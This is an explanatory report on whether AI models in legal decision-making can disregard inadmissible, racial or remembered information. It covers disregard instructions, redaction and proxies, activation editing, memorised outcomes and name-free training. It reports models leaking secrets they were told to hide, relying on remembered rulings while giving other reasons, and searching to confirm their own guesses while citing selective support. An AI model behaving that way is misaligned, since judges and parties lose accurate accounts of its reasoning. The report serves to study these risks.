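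The other bias is the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. Most of the models showed this bias more strongly than people did. After reading that a classmate broke a student's iPad, the models raised the student's moral rating by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. However, each version was run only ten times, and some answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so its average is not very reliable. A prestigious employer may also pay higher salaries, which could justify part of a larger award.

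Information that models are supposed to use can also have little effect on their decisions. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors of varying political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of decisions stayed the same when Wu added the statement. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict became harsher.

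The prompt told these simulated jurors to consider the statement, so their resistance to it does not show that they could have disregarded it. Information may leave a decision unchanged simply because it is unpersuasive. Results from simulated jurors also may not apply to real ones. Harrington and Stillwell found in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini did not faithfully replicate jurors' reasoning.

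### Why the results differ

The studies asked for different kinds of decision, which partly explains the apparent contradiction between their results. The war-crimes appeal had two possible outcomes and a precedent that favoured one of them, so a detail that slightly favoured the defendant would have no visible effect unless it changed the outcome. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs, which left almost no room for sympathy to show an effect. A prison sentence, by contrast, is measured in months, so even a weak influence can change it slightly.

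The studies also differ in size. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o on a single case 100 times, while Hu and colleagues used more than a thousand documents and could detect much smaller effects. An effect can be statistically clear in a study that large and still make little difference to any one defendant.

The irrelevant facts also differ in how often they appear with particular outcomes in models' training text. Court documents and news reports describe many sentences given to men and to women, and a model that has learned to predict those sentences has probably learned how they differ by sex. Few documents would lead a model to learn that joining a reconciliation commission changes the legal meaning of aiding a crime.

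Finally, the studies tested different models. Hu and colleagues mostly used small and mid-size models that do not reason step by step before they answer. Sympathy did not affect the decisions of Gemini 3 Pro, which does reason this way, in either of Posner and Saran's experiments. But a reasoning model from DeepSeek was not significantly fairer than the others in the Chinese cases, so reasoning may not be enough where the law leaves more discretion.

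Most of these considerations weigh against the builder's case. The award is an amount of money, the tribunal has some discretion over what the defective tiling is worth, and the offer bears directly on that figure.

### Does a warning help?

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an instruction to disregard something. The "judges" in the title are models that grade text, such as a summary or an answer to a question, not judges in court. The researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, and sometimes added a note that the text was a revision and had already received a certain score. They picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

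Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. This is anchoring, the pull of a number already seen, and it affects people too. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points. Legal software that works in several steps could have the same problem if an early assessment of a claim stays in the context while the model writes the final draft.

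The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to disregard any earlier scores and any information about revisions. This did not help on one scoring task, where the note lowered the average score by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning did help when GPT-4.1 labelled messages by whether they complied with a company's rules. On messages that an earlier system had labelled correctly, adding a wrong label to the context cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was there. But the warning did not fully protect the model on messages that the earlier system had got wrong, where it corrected 30% of the errors when it did not see the old label and 23% when it did.

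The scoring task also exposed a weakness in the swap test. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher. With the warning, the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the note still lowered the result by nearly half a point. A tester who changed only the number would have concluded that the warning worked. In the same way, changing the homeowner's offer from $30,000 to $5,000 could miss an effect that comes from the existence of any offer, such as an impression that the homeowner admits owing something. The tester would also need a version of the file with no offer. (The note mentioned a revision as well as a score, so the score may not have caused the whole drop.)

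The kind of warning may matter. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether documents were up to date, and they missed problems when they were also given an incomplete log. When the log was described as incomplete or presented as less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the problems it had led them to miss. Claude caught seven of its eight, though that result was not statistically significant. The warning named a specific and true defect, and the models had the documents that revealed it. False alarms also returned, which suggests that the models switched from the log to the documents rather than weighing the two on each point. A settlement offer is harder to deal with, because it isn't false and the rest of the file may not contain a clear answer to use instead.

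### Secrets that show up in stories

An instruction to hide something is related to an instruction to disregard it, and a model following it can still reveal the information indirectly. Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories and had to choose which was written with a given secret word. The word never appeared in the stories, but the model choosing between them was right in up to 79% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

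The instruction to keep the word secret had some effect. When the researchers gave the word without asking for secrecy, the reader matched almost every story for four of the five models in the main analysis. Asking for secrecy lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of those four. It made no difference for Opus, whose rate was 78% either way.

The researchers then gave a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret. The reader's accuracy fell below 50% for every model except DeepSeek V3.2, reaching 27% for Llama 4 and 9% for GPT-5.4. The stories still contained information about the word, because reversing the reader's choices would usually have given the right answer. For example, when the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car.

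Engel and colleagues note that some jury research has found a similar overcorrection. In the builder's case, a forceful instruction might push the award away from $30,000 without making it independent of the offer. That would be just as improper, and it could hurt either party, depending on whether the award rose or fell.

Writing a story is very different from reaching a verdict, though. A writer can choose among many settings and plots that are about equally good, so even a slight influence from the secret can determine the choice. The secret leaked less into more constrained writing. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, and five-paragraph essays showed clear leakage for only one of five models. Holtzman and West also think that a longer, richer prompt might mask a secret, and a case file is far longer than the prompts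 they used.

A decision that follows from a clear rule is probably more like the jokes than the stories. The story results are more worrying for the parts of a judgment that leave more choice, such as how to describe a witness or where to set an amount within a reasonable range. Leakage also increased for all five main models when the secret was in the user's message instead of the operator's standing instructions. This counts against legal use, because a judge would normally paste a file into the user's message.

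A trace of forbidden information in a draft does not prove that the information changed the outcome. A reader might be able to tell that the model had seen a settlement offer even if the offer did not affect the award. Missed traces are a more serious problem for a court that relies on reading drafts. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that ordinary answers can carry traces of private information in the context even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it, and a judge who looks for forbidden facts in the wording could miss them.

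### The missing test

No published study appears to have given a model inadmissible evidence, told it to disregard that evidence, and measured the effect on a legal decision. Researchers have examined related questions. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment that varied the defendant's race and social status, among other things. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) examined biases from the order of evidence and from judgments made partway through a case.

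The jury experiments provide a suitable design. For the builder's invoice, a tester would need one version of the file without the offer, one with it, and one with both the offer and an instruction to disregard it. If the offer changes the awards and the instruction returns them to their level without the offer, the instruction works for that model and that kind of case. The tester should also vary the size of the offer and the force of the instruction, to catch overcorrection. The hypothetical cases that Wistrich and colleagues gave to judges would be a good starting point because human results exist for them, but a tester would have to change the details in case the article was in the models' training data.

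## Does removing a fact remove its influence?

If a clerk blacks out the homeowner's $30,000 offer before the file reaches the model, the model has nothing to disregard. Exclusion avoids the problem that makes instructions unreliable, but the rest of the file may still hint at the missing fact. A later email in which the homeowner refuses to go any higher implies an earlier offer, and the builder's reply may suggest its size.

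Those emails are proxies for the offer. A proxy is permitted information that is correlated with forbidden information and can stand in for it. Most research on proxies concerns race, which is correlated with names, addresses, schools and much else. California has tried excluding race on a large scale, by hiding it from prosecutors while they decide whether to charge someone.

### Race-blind charging

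In many places, prosecutors make this decision largely from a written police report. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that removes signs of race from the report before the prosecutor reads it. The software masks explicit mentions of race, physical details such as hair and eye colour, people's names, and places. It also masks police officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer works. To avoid masking too much, it looks for clues such as a house number before a street name, and it leaves "black jacket" unmasked. It replaces each name with a label such as "Victim 1" so the prosecutor can still follow who did what.

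The prosecutor reads the redacted report and records a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviews everything, including the original report and any photographs or video, and makes the final decision. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must explain why.

To test the redaction, a member of the research team read the redacted reports and tried to guess whether each case involved a Black suspect. The researchers scored the guesses by AUC, which is the chance that a guesser ranks a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The reader scored 0.65 when judging reports one at a time and 0.70 when comparing pairs. A model given only the alleged crime, which a prosecutor has to know, scored 0.63, while a model given the full case details apart from race scored 0.92.

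For a human reader, then, the redaction worked nearly as well as it practically could. But a model that read the redacted reports scored 0.75, so the reports still contained clues that the person had missed. A court that redacts a file for an AI system can't assume that the system will infer as little from it as a human reader would.

The pilot provides weaker evidence on whether redaction changes decisions. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that had a race-blind review and 52% of the others, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the type of case. With only about 400 reviews, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They also found no significant racial difference in the office's earlier decisions after accounting for the facts of the cases, so there may have been little bias to remove.

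The final decision was not blind either. It reversed the preliminary one in 144 of 416 cases, so about a third of the outcomes were decided after the limit had ended. These reversals don't show that race mattered, since the prosecutors also saw new evidence at the second stage.

### What California requires

Harvard Kennedy School's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County that led to a statewide law in California. That law, *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022), added race-blind charging to the Penal Code, and prosecutors have had to follow it since January 2025.

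California law requires prosecutors' offices to redact the "direct means" of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) define these as stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion. Offices may also remove indirect clues, such as an address, but don't have to. The guidelines' example of a properly redacted report still mentions the suspect's "long black hair".

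Someone not involved in charging the case must redact the file, by hand or with software. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts then decides only whether to bring any charge. The same prosecutor later reviews the full file and makes a second decision. The office must record any change between the two decisions and the reason for it, and disclose both on request after sentencing or dismissal.

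This procedure takes time and does not suit every kind of evidence. Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, reports that offices using the researchers' software spent about 20% longer on cases with a blind review. Software can't easily remove race from photographs or videos, so this evidence must wait until the second review. If it is too important to postpone, prosecutors can take the case out of the blind process.

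### How much the redaction leaves behind

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a newer version of the software that they had developed themselves. bc2 uses GPT-4.1 to find and redact race-related information. California prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and checked 1,067 of them for missed redactions. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did most of the checking, and the researchers corrected for its errors using a sample of human judgments. The software, bc2, had missed at least one legally required redaction in 3.3% of the reports. The figure was 6.7% when they also counted places, which bc2 removes although the law doesn't require it. An earlier version had failed on 30%, partly because it did not reliably recognise police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a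 white woman. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports, but that presumably includes only the mistakes somebody noticed.

Even perfect redaction would leave clues to race. To measure them, Walia and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.3, rate each report for many kinds of clue, including clothing, vehicles and ways of speaking. They used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white, then repeated the prediction without the clues that each form of redaction would remove. They compared people only within the same county, because a prosecutor always knows which county a case comes from.

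| Information available | AUC within a county |
|---|---|
| Unredacted report | 0.82 |
| Report after the redactions California requires | 0.70 |
| Report after everything bc2 targets | 0.63 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.53 |

If the last row is the lowest level that redaction could realistically reach, California's requirements remove about 41% of the avoidable signal and bc2 removes about 66%. bc2 removes more because it also redacts places and physical details such as hairstyle, and Walia and colleagues suggest that the state should require this too. They would still leave in some information that may suggest race, such as dialect in a victim's words, because the prosecutor needs to know what the victim said.

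These figures describe what a model could infer, and experienced prosecutors may do better or worse. Walia and colleagues also warn that prosecutors may make assumptions about the missing information. If most suspects in a county come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume every anonymous suspect does too and treat them all more harshly.

A randomised trial should give better evidence on whether redaction changes decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to race-blind or ordinary review. They would then test whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

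Race can also influence the decision to arrest someone, and redacting the report before a prosecutor reads it doesn't change that decision. *Arrested but Not Prosecuted*, a study of California data, found that in virtually every county, arrests of Black and Hispanic people were less likely to lead to court than arrests of white people. Its preferred explanation is that police arrest Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence, so prosecutors reject those cases more often.

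### A worked example of a proxy

Suppose a court wants to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. Its records cover two groups of 500 people. In the first group, 30% missed court, compared with 20% in the second. District 1 is home to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and everyone else lives in district 2. Within each group, people in both districts missed court at the same rate, so a person's district has no effect of its own.

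The court deletes the group from its data and predicts from the district alone. District 1 contains 400 people from the first group, of whom 120 missed court, and 100 from the second, of whom 20 did. That makes 140 out of 500, or 28%. In district 2, the total is 30 + 80 = 110 out of 500, or 22%. The tool therefore predicts 28% for everyone in district 1 and 22% for everyone in district 2. The average prediction for each group is:

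First group: (0.8 × 28%) + (0.2 × 22%) = 26.8%

Second group: (0.2 × 28%) + (0.8 × 22%) = 23.2%

Deleting group membership from the data has reduced the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 3.6. It has also created errors for individuals. A member of the second group who lives in district 1 now gets a prediction of 28%, which is 8 points above the group's actual rate, because most residents there belong to the other group.

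The remaining gap depends on how well the proxy separates the groups. In this symmetrical example, it equals 10 × (0.8 − 0.2)², or 3.6 points. Deleting one column matters less when the system has more information about people. If the court added people's jobs, schools and phone types, and these details together sorted the groups 95% to 5% instead of 80% to 20%, the gap would be 10 × (0.95 − 0.05)², or 8.1 points.

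### Should the law test inputs or outcomes?

In *The Input Fallacy*, a study of mortgage pricing, Gillis (2022) argues that rules about inputs fail because of this problem when a machine-learning system makes the decision. US fair-lending law has traditionally examined what a lender took into account, which made more sense when a loan officer considered a few facts.

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, Gillis (2023) tested the idea with a simulation based on real mortgage data. A simulated lender learns from 2,000 past borrowers and then predicts the risk of default for 2,000 new ones. The defaults are also simulated, so the results illustrate how such a system can behave but do not measure discrimination by any real lender.

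Oxford Law Blogs' *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020) lists four kinds of input rule Gillis rejects: excluding protected characteristics such as race, excluding their proxies too, allowing only approved inputs, and using statistics to neutralise the effect of the protected characteristic. The district example shows why the first is not enough. Excluding proxies as well is hard because almost any useful fact about a borrower correlates somewhat with race, and several weak correlations can add up to a strong one. Even an approved input such as income may be a proxy.

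She also found that giving the algorithm a protected characteristic can reduce disparities. This can happen when the same fact means different things for different groups. If a short credit history often indicates risk in one group but only a lack of access to banks in another, a model that isn't given the group has to treat both histories alike.

Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead, by examining the prices the algorithm produces for different borrowers. The usual swap test, which changes a person's race in the lender's records and checks whether the result changes, can't detect the influence of even strong proxies if the model never receives race. The tester has to compare results across groups of real or realistic people.

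Others would keep input tests but improve them. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each input, based on how US courts handle employment discrimination. It argues that many methods of correcting outcomes are unlikely to be lawful. An input test also shows a developer which variable to remove, while an outcome test may reveal a disparity without identifying its cause.

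Gillis's argument is strong for decisions made in large numbers, such as loans or bail, where an unfair pattern is the main concern. It applies less well to extra-record information, because a party has a right to answer the evidence in their own case, and good average results across other cases would not make up for losing that right. It is also usually fine for a judge to infer a fact from documents both sides have seen. Proxies in the record are a problem mainly when the law forbids certain uses of the underlying fact, as it does with race or a settlement offer.

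### Using race to remove its effects

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) defends statistical neutralisation, which Gillis rejects. It proposes two versions for pretrial risk tools, which help judges decide whom to release before trial. Both versions separate the direct effects of race, which arise when a tool uses race itself, from its proxy effects, which arise when a tool uses something correlated with race, such as criminal history. Both use race to build the tool but not to score a defendant.

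Under the first remedy, the developer includes race when training the model, so that it doesn't attribute differences associated with race to other inputs. The tool then scores every defendant using the same average value for race. In the worked example, a model trained on both group and district would attribute 10 points to group and none to district. With everyone set halfway between the groups, it would predict 25% for each person, which removes the gap.

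Under the second approach, the developer trains the model only on white defendants and applies it to everyone. If the second group in the example were white, the model would learn a rate of 20% in both districts and predict that rate for everyone. The gap would disappear too, but the predictions would be 5 points too low on average. A court that released everyone below a fixed level of risk might therefore release more people.

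The remedies don't remove every difference between groups. Suppose district 1 is far from the courthouse, and living there adds 4 points to anyone's chance of missing a hearing. Both remedies are designed to keep that effect, because distance from court affects attendance whatever a person's race. The first group's average prediction would still be 2.4 points higher, because more of its members live in district 1.

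In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie used data from New York City's pretrial system to test commonly used algorithms and their own two remedies. They found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms included variables correlated with race, and the resulting proxy effects disadvantaged Black defendants. Both remedies substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with those algorithms.

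Both remedies face a legal objection because they use race, the attribute they are meant to neutralise. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, courts are suspicious of any government decision that classifies people by race. The first remedy requires the race of everyone in the training data, and the second uses race to select whose data to include. Yang and Dobbie can answer that two defendants who differ only in race will get the same score. But they accept that their findings call for a "fundamental rethinking" of equal protection law for algorithms, and a court buying a tool today can't count on that rethinking happening. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) found that existing policies sometimes contradict each other on how to treat particular demographic features.

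In practice, a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs can often divide an effect between race and its proxies in several ways that predict equally well. The developer may then have no firm basis for deciding how much of the effect to remove.

### Editing a model's internal representations

A language model can infer a person's race from a name or a college in a file, and then use the inference. There is no column for race to delete, so researchers have tried to remove the inference by changing the model's calculations as it runs.

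At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. These numbers work like the coordinates of a point in a space, and many concepts appear to correspond to particular directions in that space. If race has such a direction, an engineer can give every activation the same value along it and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring decisions. They first gave models invented scenarios that signalled either a Black or a white person, and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gave them the direction of race. They scaled each coordinate by how much it normally varies, and shortened the result to a length of one. Call this direction *u*. They then found the midpoint, *b*, between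 the two groups' average positions along it. Whenever the model produced an activation *v*, they replaced it with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the direction of race. If the groups' average positions were 6 and 2, the midpoint would be 4. An activation at 5.5 would move to 4, and so would every other one, while everything at right angles to that direction would stay the same. They edited every layer and every token, and treated gender in the same way.

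A simpler method is to project the direction out by setting every position along it to zero. Karvonen and Marks found that this could badly damage some models, including Gemma 3, which then failed to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any of the model's usual values along that direction, whereas the midpoint lies between two of them.

The researchers compared the edits with prompts that told models not to discriminate. In simple tests, where little changed except the candidate's race or gender, the prompts almost eliminated bias. The prompts stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking models to reason before answering removed the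 bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the hiring instructions became more selective. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The edits reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. They also worked when the résumés gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The researchers had found the direction of race using different text, so the edit could catch a proxy that nobody had listed. Redaction software would have had to recognise the college as a clue and remove it.

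The method lowered Mistral Small 24B's score on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. The researchers considered only Black and white candidates and two genders. Like Yang and Dobbie's remedies, the method needs examples labelled with the forbidden attribute to find what to remove.

An edit that works in the setting where it was developed can also fail in another. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier method, by Nguyen and Tan, roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. Their own edit did transfer from invented scenarios to real résumés. But a court file is much longer and more varied than a résumé, so a court would need to test the edit on its own files.

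More recent work has looked at smaller parts of the model, individual neurons, each of which produces a single number in an activation. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) looks for neurons that respond differently to two prompts that differ only in one demographic attribute, then sets those neurons to zero. This relies on the hypothesis that bias is concentrated in a few identifiable neurons. If a model spreads the same information over many others, zeroing a few will leave much of it in place. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) changes neurons that respond strongly to racial and ethnic cues to find out whether they affect the model's behaviour.

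*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) investigates whether developers can remove bias while keeping a model's ability to recognise demographic groups, since removing all demographic information can harm performance where it is relevant. Courts would also need that ability, because a model that helps with a petition under California's Racial Justice Act has to understand evidence about race without favouring anyone because of their race. An edit that holds race at a neutral value throughout the file could help prevent favouritism but interfere with the model's understanding of that evidence.

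Most courts could not make such an edit themselves. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so Karvonen and Marks tested their edits only on models whose weights are public. A court that uses a commercial model through a company's service normally just sends and receives text, so the developer would have to make the edit and the court would have to trust that the edit was in place.

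## Can knowledge from training be kept out of a decision?

Redacting a file changes a model's context, but the model's answer also depends on its weights. If the training data included angry reviews of a builder, the model may treat his invoice as less reliable, and redacting the file can't remove that influence.

How much a model could know about a case depends partly on timing. It can't remember the result of a dispute that began after its training ended, so in a new case the main risk is what it learned earlier about the parties, or about facts such as the price of tiling. Remembered outcomes matter when a case returns to court, such as for a retrial after an appeal court has overturned the first verdict. They also matter when a court tests a tool on past motions, as Los Angeles does, because a model that had seen the rulings could pass the test and then do worse on new motions.

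*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes the case of Joyce Hargress, who went to a US appeals court after losing her claim for disability benefits. The researchers told a model to predict the result using only information that was public before 29 December 2017, two months before the court ruled against her on 27 February 2018. The model gave her no chance of winning, and all five facts it listed as evidence described the court's ruling. When a checking step made it discard those facts and try again, it gave her a 15% chance. The model had dated the ruling to January 2018, so it may have made up a likely ending rather than remembered the real one, but neither would be a proper basis for a decision.

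### How hiding names exposed remembered outcomes

Most remembered outcomes are harder to spot, because the model doesn't write them down. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for them in 2,795 real claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They asked a model, Qwen3-14B, to judge each claim from its own knowledge alone. Then they replaced names, places and dates with placeholders and asked again. They excluded 241 claims that contained nothing to replace, leaving 2,554.

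When placeholders replaced the names in the claims, the model's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims that it labelled false rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. The two changes nearly cancelled out because 68% of the claims were false. Answering "false" every time would have been just as accurate as the model was without the names. For example, the model had labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 true with full confidence, and it labelled the claim false with equal confidence once the placeholders hid who was running, where and when.

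Hiding names also makes a claim harder to check, so Lu and Setiawan needed a model that could not have learned the outcomes in training. They used GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training text ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. They also tested a second modern model, phi-4.

| Model | True claims recognised, with names | True claims recognised, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% | 13.1% |
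| phi-4 | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL (control) | 39.4% | 68.6% |

The control model moved in the opposite direction. Lu and Setiawan also checked whether the modern models simply drift towards "false" when a claim is vague. That would lower the models' confidence equally for true and false claims, but it fell about three times as much for true ones. The control model's confidence shifted almost equally for both.

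The control is not a very good match, however. GPT-2-XL was right only 60.6% of the time even with the names, which is worse than always answering "false", so its results may not tell us much about how a capable model without the memories would behave. Also, nobody could confirm that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine for an unnamed disease. Still, the result shows that accuracy can stay steady despite a large change in which answers are right. A court that tests a tool with and without the parties' names should therefore report the results separately for motions that judges granted and motions they denied.

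### Do models remember court cases?

Models know a lot of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided on a point of law) belongs to a case that the passage cites. When Demir removed the passage and left only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, was correct 34.7% of the time.

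However, the models didn't need this knowledge when they had the passage. When Demir replaced every case name and citation in it with an invented one, the ten models' scores fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) had introduced this test earlier and found a similar result with GPT-4o, whose answers stayed the same 88% of the time. Courts generally want a tool to know the law, so this kind of memory is less worrying than memory of who won.

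Zhang and colleagues tested for remembered results with 100 US Supreme Court cases. They told a model, Qwen3.5-35B, to predict each ruling using only information from before the decision, and to list the facts it relied on. They then measured how much of the prediction came from facts that became public too late:

share from later facts = (sum of |*φ*ᵢ| for the later facts) / (sum of |*φ*ᵢ| for all the facts)

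Here *φ*ᵢ is the effect of fact *i* on the prediction. The researchers estimated it by having the model predict again from many combinations of the facts and averaging the change each fact made. If three facts had effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last was too recent, the share would be 20%.

For the Supreme Court cases, the share was 11.7%. The model scored 0.815 with the later facts and 0.813 after a checking step instructed it to remove any it had used, so they hardly improved its predictions. But the share counts only the facts that the model listed, so it would be zero if the model based its prediction on a memorized ruling and gave other reasons.

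A comparison with cases the model can't have seen avoids this problem. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) compared two models' predictions for 100 older US federal cases with their predictions for 90 cases decided after the models' training ended. Each prediction was scored as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability that the party bringing the case to the court wins, and *y* is 1 if that party won and 0 if not. One model scored 0.757 on the older cases and 0.707 on the newer ones, and the other scored 0.675 and 0.647.

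Both models did slightly better on cases whose outcomes may have been in their training data, but the two sets contained different cases, and the newer ones may have been harder. The scores were also very low. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75, better than three of the four results. Because these models predicted so badly, their results are weak evidence about whether stronger models recall outcomes.

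*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) also found no sign of memorisation. It tested nine models on decisions from five European countries, and all nine were a little less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. If memorisation were the reason, the models that could not have seen the newer decisions should have lost the most accuracy. Published training dates show that two of the models could not have seen them, and those two lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 to 3.0 for the rest. However, most of the tasks involved identifying the type of case or document, and few involved identifying who won.

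A model can also score well without remembering anything if the text it receives reveals the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using summaries of judgments written after the tribunal had decided. Phrases such as "respondents failed to" hinted at the result. A simple model trained only on 200 such phrases outperformed law PhD students who predicted from the same summaries. Removing the phrases before training barely reduced a model's performance, so it could find other useful information. A vendor that reports high accuracy on past judgments should therefore check whether the text hints at the results, as well as whether the model remembers them.

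### Searching for what the model already believes

An AI tool that searches for sources may still draw on what it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this with BrowseComp, a test of AI systems that search the web for obscure facts. With search switched off and four attempts at each question, one model answered 44.5% correctly.

The researchers then used a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. They left the search tool working but removed every document that supported a correct answer. Six models that had averaged 26.1% without any search now averaged 6.2%. The remaining documents included misleading near misses, which may have drawn the models away from correct guesses.

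The researchers also traced where each search query came from. More than half of the queries started from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and this share grew as the search went on. When a search found a document that supported the answer, the models used it less than a third of the time. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly searching to confirm their own guesses.

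To test search without this advantage, the researchers had people write 335 new questions that depended on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them without search. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed a similar amount of effort for both.

A legal tool that worked this way could begin with an assumption about the builder, search the file for support and cite a real document. The citation would look the same as if the tool had based its conclusion on that document. A judge who opened the document could check that it supports the statement, but not whether the tool had ignored other documents that contradicted the statement.

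### Replacing the names in the file

The simplest remedy is to stop the model from recognising the parties. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used summaries of 500 US appeals and had a model change the names of people and organisations, because language models "have almost certainly seen the original opinion". A court could do the same with a case file and restore the real names in the draft. CEPEJ already recommends pseudonyms for privacy.

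This works only if the remaining facts don't identify the case. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether models could name people in anonymised Swiss court rulings, and even the best models did poorly. They did much better with anonymised Wikipedia articles, whose subjects are usually better known. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the Swiss result may no longer hold, but well-known subjects are probably still easier to identify. A pseudonym will hide a local builder better than a company whose collapse was widely reported.

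Pseudonyms also allow a swap test, which compares the model's results on two versions of the builder's file, one with the real names and one with invented names. The invented names should suggest the same sex and ethnic background as the real ones. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of training data about this builder from the effect of the model's biases about groups.

### Training a model without names

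In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea earlier, during training. They used software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training text, and replaced each with a numbered placeholder, such as PERSON184. A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but can get a different one in the next. If two articles discussed the builder, a model could learn from both how building disputes work, but could not connect them through his name. The researchers left numbers and dates in place because they thought the text would make less sense without them.

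The researchers trained each name-free model from scratch on the name-free text and trained a matching ordinary model on the original text. When someone uses a name-free model, software replaces the names in the question and documents, then restores the original names in the answer.

Cohen and colleagues report that the name-free models were close to random on factual questions when they had no documents to consult, but more accurate than ordinary models when they did. The table gives results for a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters (individual weights), which answered using passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

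| Test | Score, ordinary model | Score, name-free model | Declined to answer, ordinary | Declined to answer, name-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |

When the search failed to find the right passage, the name-free model scored 62.7 and the ordinary one 54.3. The gap was smaller when the search found the passage, with scores of 89.4 and 86.1. A court would probably welcome a model that declines more often when the file lacks an answer, because someone can then ask the parties for evidence.

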